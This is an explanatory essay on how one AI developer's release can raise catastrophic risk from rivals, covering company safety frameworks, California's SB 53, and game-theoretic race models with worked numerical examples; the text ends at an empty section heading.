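# How One AI Developer's Release Can Raise the Risk from Others

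## Frontier releases and risk assessments made one company at a time

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Before releasing a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and decide what safeguards it needs. Each resulting risk assessment covers only one company's models. But the companies compete, and a release by one can change how carefully another tests.

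Suppose developer A releases a model that beats everything on the market while developer B has six more weeks of testing planned for its own model. B's managers now want to release in four weeks, so they cut two weeks of testing. B's model has the same training data, methods and abilities as before, but it will be riskier at release because testers would have spent those two weeks looking for ways around its safeguards, and engineers would have fixed the ones they found.

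Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the same pattern in general terms. They write that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other companies face pressure to respond quickly with their own releases, and often cut planned safety evaluations short. This is an argument from incentives and does not establish how often this happens in practice.

The chain assumes that a model's danger depends on its developer's conduct as well as on the technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. In his view, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards the developer puts in place and how it tests them. If he is right, anything that changes the developer's conduct, including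 a rival's release, changes the risk.

### From training to release

Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, so pausing releases does not by itself stop a company from training its next model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

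The steps in between are roughly similar at the large developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes them fairly fully. The company first runs quick, repeatable tests that approximate how much a model could help with, say, a cyberattack. Some of these can rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached that level, so OpenAI also looks at slower evidence from experts who try to break the model, outside consultants, and expensive third-party evaluations. It then adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with those safeguards in place. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards reduce it. Otherwise, the company records why it considers the risk acceptable and may release the model.

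A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Most of these frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

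OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

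In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber abilities. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

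A threshold based on capability may not reflect the risk that B adds by dropping two weeks of tests. Aviation regulators state acceptable risk as a probability of harm. In the United States, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for such a figure. B's model is exactly as capable after the change of schedule as before, so its measured capability has no reason to rise. It may even fall, since testers with less time draw out less of what a model can do. Even without a hurried schedule, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because progress in the software built around models and in techniques for drawing out their abilities adds uncertainty.

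The effect of a rival's release also depends on how much of its own process a developer can change under pressure. Drug companies compete hard but rarely race each other to the bottom on safety, which Grey and Segerie credit to strict approval rules, liability and the preferences of doctors and patients. A drug company can't skip the last part of a required trial to beat a rival to market. AI developers have more freedom because they choose most of their own tests and decide how long to spend on them. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. However, GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists some safeguards that Anthropic promises to keep whatever its competitors do, including a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological misuse. A rival's release can most easily affect the parts of the process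 that no such promise covers.

### Why the assessments stop at the company's edge

California's law on frontier AI, which AGORA (2025) reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing that risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. These duties apply to each developer separately. The law lets each developer define its own thresholds and sets no minimum testing period, so B can lawfully drop its two weeks of testing if it did not commit to them in its own framework.

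B also has practical reasons to limit its assessment to its own model. It can experiment on that model and see its test results, but it can't do either with A's. It can also strengthen only its own safeguards.

The companies know that assessing one developer at a time leaves out part of the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of multiple developers, and that what matters to society is the risk from all of them together. But it defines the scope of the company's regular Risk Reports as the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly rests much of its case about misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developer did not intend) on evidence from inside the company: experience with earlier Anthropic models, the training processes behind the current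 ones, and the monitoring of their internal use. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks include provisions on risk from other developers' models, but the models each company assesses are still its own.

Ziosi and colleagues find that combining risks is a weak point even within one company. Frameworks usually assess each kind of risk separately, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, often without specifying how to combine the results into one judgment for the whole model. Ziosi and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how to measure risk so that its build-up across the industry stays visible.

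### Measuring the risk from several developers

A developer's stand-alone risk is the probability that its models would cause a catastrophe if its rivals did not influence its conduct. For B, this is the risk with all six weeks of testing. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the developers considered causes a catastrophe. If A and B each have a stand-alone risk of 1 percent, and the two risks are independent, the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent. This is slightly less than the sum of 2 percent, which double-counts the case in which both developers cause a catastrophe.

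Any such probability must refer to a period of time. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, corresponding to a probability of about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12). With a hazard rate, we can also account for a second effect of B's change of plan, besides the lost testing. B's model is in public use two weeks earlier, so the world is exposed to it for two more weeks.

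An externality is a harm that falls on others, so whoever causes it tends to ignore it. In Gan's economic model, a catastrophe at any one company wipes out what all of them stand to gain. A company that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. Gan calls the part that falls on others the hazard externality. It would exist even if rivals never reacted. A race response is an additional effect, in which a rival's gain in capability causes a developer to change its testing, safeguards or release date. When developer A's release causes such a change at developer B, A has added to the danger through a model it did not build and does not control.

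### Three ways to link two developers' risks

The risks from A's and B's models can be connected in different ways even if the companies are not racing, and these connections are easy to confuse with one another.

Two companies' risks can be linked by a shared cause. Suppose companies A and B train their models in similar ways and both models end up with the same flaw, so that the same trick defeats both sets of safeguards. Finding the flaw in A's model then gives reason to suspect it in B's. But A's release did not put the flaw in B's model, and withdrawing A's model would not remove it.

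Another is a technical interaction, where the danger comes from the two models operating together. An attacker might get half of a plan from A's model and half from B's, with each half harmless enough for the model to supply. Or software agents built on the two models might interact in ways that neither company tested. A's decision does matter here, since the combination requires both models to be available, but B's staff have done nothing differently.

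In the behavioural response, B's people learn what A has done and change what they do, as in the case of the two dropped weeks. This is the link that concerns the race between developers. It works through schedules, budgets and meetings, which examining the models would not reveal.

All three can operate at once. If B hurries, its testers may miss the very flaw that its model shares with A's.

### The causal claim

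The claim that A's release raises the risk from B is a comparison between two courses of events that are alike up to A's decision. In one, A releases its model. In the other, A holds it back. Write R for the probability of catastrophe from B's models over some stated period:

effect of A's release on B's risk = R(A releases) − R(A holds back)

Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that B's safeguards have a serious hole. If A holds back, B tests for six weeks, which would find such a hole 80 percent of the time. If A releases, B tests for four weeks, which would find it 60 percent of the time. The chance that B releases a model with an undetected hole is then 4 percent if A holds back and 8 percent if A releases. If one undetected hole in four leads to catastrophe, A's release raises B's risk of causing one by one percentage point, from 1 percent to 2 percent.

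The difference in B's risk may not come entirely from B's conduct. A's model might also help attackers break into B's, which is a technical interaction. Isolating the race response requires assuming that A's model is released either way, then comparing B's risk on the hurried schedule with B's risk on the original one. The difference could also be negative, since B may decide to test for longer if A's release goes badly in public.

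The effect of A's release on B is hard to measure because no one can observe what B would have done without it. If B releases a month after A, B may be responding to A, or both companies may have received new chips in the same season and finished training at about the same time. A record of release dates cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither can a comparison of B's risk before and after A's release, because B's model was changing anyway.

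Comparing "A releases" with "A holds back" can understate A's effect on B, because a rival can respond to a capability before its release, or to one it only suspects. In August 2026, every competitor could learn from OpenAI's announcement about Astra that the company might have a model with Critical cyber abilities, while the model was still in testing. Leaks, hiring and guesswork can also lead rivals to such conclusions, though less accurately. B might therefore cut its testing because of a model that A later decides not to release, or one that does not exist. If B has already hurried because of an announcement, the release itself may change little, and the comparison will show only a small difference even though A's gain in capability had a large effect. The comparison then has to be with a world in which A never gained the capability, or in which B never believed that A had.

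In the invented example, A and B each start with a stand-alone risk of 1 percent, and B's rises to 2 percent once B reacts to A's release. A would still assess its own risk at 1 percent. B might record 1 percent or 2 percent, depending on whether it made its assessment before or after changing its schedule, and even the higher figure would not show that A's release caused the increase. This raises the questions of whether developers' reactions to each other make the total risk larger than the sum of their separate assessments, and whether any method of accounting for risk can record the difference.

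## How a rival's gain changes the choice between speed and safety

When A releases a better model, B's managers can hurry, carry on as planned or slow down. Game theorists have built several models to predict which they will do. In the simplest, each developer chooses once between speed and safety, knowing that its rivals face the same choice.

### A race for one prize

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and no other team finishes, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works as intended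 with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster every team gets 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Even between companies that don't hate each other, e can be high if coming second means missing out on most of the prize.

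Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and write Δ for the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no bigger than (1 − e)s, so the most caution the leader can afford is

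leader's safety = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. If the leader were more careful than this, the runner-up would undercut it. If it were less careful, it would run extra risk for nothing.

Suppose B leads with a capability of 1.5, A has 0.9, and enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.6, so B chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Then a breakthrough raises A's capability to 1.3. The gap shrinks to 0.2, B cuts its safety level to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. B still wins, and its capability hasn't changed. All the added danger comes from B's AI, although A's breakthrough caused it. A is also worse off, since it still loses and the race is now much more likely to end in disaster. In practice, Armstrong and colleagues suggest, teams might reach such a point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

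If A keeps improving, the effect reverses:

| A's capability | Winner | Gap | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1.3 | B | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.5 | tie | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1.9 | A | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2.3 | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, a gain that brings two developers level is dangerous, while one that puts a developer far ahead lets it slow down. Whether A's release raises the risk from B therefore depends partly on how close it leaves them. The percentages are not forecasts, since a tie makes disaster certain only because, in this model, the tiniest advantage decides the race.

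### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give two teams a 0 percent chance of disaster if they know nothing, 33 percent if each knows its own capability, and 42 percent if everything is public. With five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. So having more teams and having more information both raise the risk here. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it has less reason to cut them.

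Neither result always holds. If teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can reduce the danger. With enmity at 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take safety risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Making capabilities public can also reduce the danger. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 82 to 73 percent at µ = 0.4, but raises it from 8 to 16 percent at µ = 3.

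*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the rule that the highest score always wins. The paper is about states, but the structure is the same. Luck now affects who wins, and a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. If one side's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 88 percent of the time at m = 10 but only 55 percent of the time at m = 1. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then produces a large gain in the chance of winning.

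Public information has two opposite effects in the model. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply to win. In the main simulation, with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. But the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the country rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Because the case was chosen as an illustration, it does not test the model, but it shows a government responding to a gain that its rival had not made, as B might if it misread a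 rumour about A.

Whether secrecy helps also depends on whether firms choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their pace over time. They find that hiding capabilities until deployment makes it harder for the firms to keep each other to a slow pace.

### When unsafe play spreads

Developers in the models so far calculate their best choice, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) they copy whoever is doing well. Two developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. Playing safe takes extra money and time. A developer that plays unsafe moves s times as fast, but if it does so in every round, it loses everything with probability p, the setback risk. Developers also earn smaller amounts in each round, and someone may expose an unsafe developer, but neither matters much when the prize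 is large and close.

Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60 percent risk of a setback that wipes out their winnings. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, earning 1 unit each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner, which would be worth 3 per round without the setback risk. With that risk, it earns 1.2 on average, and its safe rival gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each on average. Playing unsafe therefore pays better whatever the other developer does, even though both would earn more if they both played safe than if they both played unsafe.

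Playing safe is better for the developers as a group when p is above 1 − 1/s. But when developers copy one another, safe play tends to spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer can win the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, while a safe developer can win half from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. The unsafe developer's total is three times as large. At a speed advantage (s) of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play tends to spread even though everyone would do better without it. With five teams, the lower threshold stays the same but the upper one rises to 94 percent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

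Han and colleagues also include developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, which is the closest the game comes to a race response. These developers barely change the result of a short race, but in a very long one, where earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, safe play usually spreads. When the risk of a setback is low, it spreads even where unsafe play would earn the developers more.

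"Better" here refers only to the developers' own average earnings. If a setback also hurt the public and that harm were counted, safe play would be better for everyone at setback risks well below 33 percent. Developers' choices therefore probably go against the common interest over a wider range of risks than Han and colleagues' thresholds indicate.

It may also be narrower when a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the game on networks like this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, and unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions. However, there are only a handful of frontier developers and most compete directly with each other, which looks more like the original game.

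### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Developers also have limited staff and computing power, and what they use for speed they can't use for safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn build their model around this constraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival.

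If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A release that brings a new competitor to the frontier could therefore make the existing developers less careful, even if the newcomer does not overtake any of them.

Above a certain market size, firms keep racing although AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains on the website of UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm, that a catastrophe costs it 150, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if two equal firms race and falls only to 40 percent if one quits. If both race, each has a 25 percent chance of winning safely, so racing is worth 25 − 75 = −50 to each.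 A firm that quits while the other continues can expect −60. Neither firm gains by quitting alone, although both would prefer no race, which is worth 0.

This also explains how an executive can call for regulation while investing heavily in the race. Quitting alone is pointless if rivals keep racing, but a rule that binds every firm would restrain the rivals too.

Restricting firms' resources, for instance by limiting their access to computing power, can make AGI more dangerous. In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. But in markets below the critical size, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms can do more safety work alongside their development. Taking resources away would therefore delay AGI in any market, but it would make AGI more dangerous in a market with a few well-funded firms and safer in a crowded one. An estimate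 of how a chip shortage at A affects the risk from B would need to include the number of other firms in the race.

### Why the response can go either way

Economists call two firms' choices strategic complements if, when one firm does more of something, the other gains more by doing it too. Price cuts by two neighbouring petrol stations are usually complements. The choices are strategic substitutes if, when one firm does more, the other gains less by doing it too. For example, when one company builds a factory big enough to supply a whole town, a rival has less reason to build its own. When A hurries, B hurries too if haste is a complement and eases off if it is a substitute.

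In Han and colleagues' game, each developer does best by matching the other when the risk of a setback is 70 percent. A developer facing a safe rival earns 1 by playing safe and 0.9 by playing unsafe. If the rival is unsafe, the developer earns almost nothing by playing safe and 0.45 by playing unsafe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm that credibly commits to more safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too.

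Some models assume, rather than derive, how one firm's progress affects its rival's incentive to advance. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that better technology at one firm never lowers the proportional gain in profit that its rival gets from advancing. This is plausible for two companies with similar products, but it excludes the case in which one firm gets so far ahead that the other sees no point in continuing.

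In older models of patent races, a firm that falls behind may become discouraged and invest less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has a similar result in its model of a risky technology. A laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model by Stafford and co-authors, a wider gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

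The payoffs in Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model help explain how this can happen. A small cut in a developer's safety raises its chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous if it does win. At the point where these effects balance,

own safety = (1 − e) × rival's safety + 1 / (m × rival's chance of winning)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. If a rival becomes more capable, its chance of winning goes up, which pushes the developer's own safety down. But a rival that pulls ahead can also afford to be more careful, and unless enmity is at its maximum, that makes the developer more careful as well. A careful rival is likelier to win safely, which makes losing less bad.

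Suppose A and B start with equal capability, with e = 1 and m = 5. Both choose a safety level of 0.40, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If A's capability then rises by 0.6, A raises its safety level to 0.70. B's chance of winning drops from 50 to 29 percent, and B cuts its safety level to 0.28. Although B now takes more risk, the overall chance of disaster falls to 42 percent.

Someone who claims that A's release raised the risk from B needs to show not only that A gained, but also where B stood before and after the release, how much B would lose by coming second, and whether B could realistically drop out. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat entry into the race as fixed, so the laggard in their model can take risks but can't drop out.

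### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

In all these models, safety measures slow a developer down. That assumption is close to literally true for testing before a release, since B can release two weeks earlier if it drops two weeks of tests. It is less true of other precautions. Monitoring a model after release takes money and computing power but need not delay the release, and work that makes a model more reliable may attract customers. A rival's gain should therefore put more pressure on B's testing schedule than on safeguards that take little time.

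The assumption that the winner takes most is more doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models at the same time, and a company whose model is second best this month can release a better one later. If coming second does a company little harm, e is low and the leader can be careful even with a rival close behind. But executives may believe that one company will soon gain a permanent advantage, and in these models their choices depend on what they believe the prize is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

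Companies could also deliberately make the prize less lopsided. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a commitment by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The firms then compete for a smaller private prize, which reduces their effective enmity. If they pledge half, and value the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, this would raise B's safety from 0.25 to 0.50.

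The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits AI companies worst. A and B both release their models, and a dangerous flaw in the less popular one can still kill people. In the case where A pulls ahead and B cuts its safety from 0.40 to 0.28, the chance of a disaster from B's AI falls from 30 to 21 percent if only the winner's AI is ever used, because B wins less often. If B releases its AI whether or not it wins, the same cut in safety raises the chance from 60 to 72 percent.

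But the safety levels would probably change. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so invests less in it. If nobody knows anyone's capability and enmity is 0.9, giving both sides equal weight reduces their safety to 55 percent of its level in the winner-only race, unless that race was mild enough for full safety. The winner-only model may therefore understate the danger from companies that all release what they build.

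Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. That holds for human extinction, but lawsuits over a cyberattack that used B's model might ruin B and leave A unharmed. B would then have a stronger reason to be careful than it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Han and colleagues' short races, the thresholds are the same whether a setback hits only the unsafe developer or its rival too, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose.

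Developers may also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy that cares less about casualties. The autocracy takes fewer precautions, and the democracy responds by choosing a lower safety level than it would against another democracy. If the same holds for companies, a careful developer would take more risks when racing a careless rival than when racing an equally capable one that shared its concerns.

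## Races over time: rushing first, pausing and shared catastrophe

In one-shot models, B's managers choose between speed and safety once. Real managers can see what A has done, wait a month and decide again. This gives B a reason to hurry, because A may release first if B waits. Economists call this kind of early move preemption. But being able to decide again also gives B a reason to hold back, because B can see whether A is holding back too and speed up again if A isn't.

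### What waiting is worth

A developer with no rivals would often do well to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a developer of artificial general intelligence that becomes safer the longer its developer studies it. After t months of safety research, the chance p that the AI is safe is

p = 1 − e^(−kt)

where k is the speed of learning. If k is 0.2, the chance is 55 percent after four months, 80 percent after eight and 91 percent after twelve.

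Suppose a safe AI would be worth 40 to the developer, deploying it costs 8, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 100. Releasing after eight months is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = 4 on average. Releasing after twelve months is worth about 19. The developer should wait unless it badly needs the money sooner.

A rival makes waiting riskier. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, each of two states can deploy a technology now, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a weaker version that it already understands. A hostile laggard that is close behind may risk deploying now rather than wait. Safety research can backfire in this model by making a dangerous version somewhat safer, because a state that would have chosen the weaker version may then deploy the dangerous one.

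In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This supports the idea that position in a race affects caution, although players in a stylised game have far less at stake than a company's managers.

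### Why a shared loss can cancel out

Tan's model has two developers. The first to release becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower, which never releases an AI of its own. Write V for the value of a safe AI, S for the follower's share of it, I for the cost of deployment, and D for what a catastrophe costs each developer. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

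The term (1 − p)D is the same in both, because a global catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader.

Suppose the leader takes everything (S = 0), V is 20, p is 80 percent, I is 8 and D is 100. Leading is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and following is worth −20. Both developers would prefer that nobody released anything, but each would rather lead than follow. If the catastrophe is twice as bad (D = 200), leading is worth −32 and following is worth −40, so leading is still better by 8.

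Now let V rise over time as the technology improves. Suppose both developers plan to release when V reaches 35, the point at which the leader breaks even. A could do better by releasing at 34, so B would want to release at 33, and so on. This stops only when leading and following are equally good, at

release threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

D does not appear in this formula. In the example, the threshold is 10 however bad a catastrophe would be, but the value at which a release is worthwhile keeps rising:

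| Cost of catastrophe to each developer | Developers release at | Leader breaks even at | Both together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 200 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| 400 | 10 | 110 | 210 |

Between the release threshold and the leader's break-even point, a developer releases even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it is wider when the catastrophe is larger.

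*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) corrects an algebra error in Tan's version and derives the exact condition for the region to exist, which is D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)). If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is zero, so any chance of a harmful catastrophe is enough for the region to exist.

Splitting the prize more equally has the opposite effect. In the first row of the table, if the follower received about 42 percent of the prize, the release threshold would reach 60, the level at which the two developers together break even.

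### When the loss does not cancel

The cancellation depends on what happens if B doesn't release. Tan compares B's release with a release by A at the same moment and with the same risk, so in this comparison B's restraint changes who wins but not the chance of catastrophe. But if A might also hold back, B's release can create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Suppose that A will release with probability q if B waits, and that waiting is worth 0 to B if A waits too. With V at 20 and D at 100, B does better by releasing only if q is above 60 percent. That threshold rises to 80 percent if D is 200, and to 96 percent if D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore deters B, unless B is almost certain that A will release.

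Tan defends this near-certainty by assuming that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is the default. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers choose before the race begins. Mutual restraint can then be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. Whether Tan's result applies to B depends heavily on what B believes about A's plans, and an announcement or a rumour could change B's belief.

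The loss also doesn't cancel out if one developer is more careful than the other. Suppose B believes that its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and that A's has only a 75 percent chance. B then has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", and its release threshold falls from 10 to 3.75 when D is 100. If B thinks A's chance is 70 percent, B would release even an AI worth nothing to stop A from releasing. This motive grows stronger the more B fears a catastrophe. Each company may believe it is the more careful one, though at most one can be right. If B instead believed that A's AI had a 90 percent chance of being safe, B's threshold would rise to 22.5.

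Finally, the developer that releases may bear more of the loss. Tan considers a regulator that requires a developer to deposit money before deployment and keeps it if the developer deploys without independent safety certification. In Tan's formula, a liability of 100 for an unsafe release raises the threshold from 10 to 35, and a liability of 200, or twice D, raises it to 60. No company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the full remedy is feasible only for smaller disasters, though Tan notes that even partial liability would help.

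Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, would not slow the race if it only convinced developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But it might also convince them that a catastrophe is more likely. If p drops from 80 to 40 percent, the release threshold doubles from 10 to 20, because a less reliable AI is less likely to win the prize.

### Two firms that can slow down

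In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give developers more options than releasing or waiting. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle safely, given the state of alignment research or institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

The danger depends on x, the distance of the more capable firm above this threshold. The hazard rate is

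h(x) = 0 if x is zero or less

h(x) = h₀ + φ(x) if x is more than zero

Here h₀ is a jump in danger when the leading firm crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and can grow as the firm moves further above the threshold, though not at an increasing rate. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

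Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a while but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. Once the firms are level, they move along the threshold at speed g. If they are a little above it, they both pause until it reaches them.

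As an example, suppose that full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three regions:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
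| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The lower boundary, (1 − g)(α − β), comes from comparing a future where both firms race with one where both pace. Their profits grow by 10 percent a year in the first and 5 percent in the second, so racing is worthwhile only if the hazard is lower than the 5 percentage points of growth it adds.

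The upper boundary, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of the safety threshold, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth in its own profits but removes the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above 10 percent a year, removing it even briefly is worth the lost growth, so always racing is no longer the leader's best choice.

Higher hazards can produce restraint here because the leader controls the danger. When it stops at the threshold, the hazard falls to zero and the leader's future profits are safer. This works even if the leader doesn't care about the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms did count harm to others.

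In the middle region, both firms are better off if both pace, but neither can make that happen alone. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens does best by racing too. If the firms can respond to each other's past conduct, each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach.

Firms may also be too far above the safety threshold for a pause to be worthwhile. In the example, if the hazard is 7 percent a year and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, two level firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if it can catch up with them within about 20 months. If it would take longer, they would lose too much by waiting, so they keep racing. Faster safety research shortens the wait. It also lowers the boundaries between the regions, from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent if the safety threshold rises at 80 percent of full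 speed.

### Models that rivals cannot see

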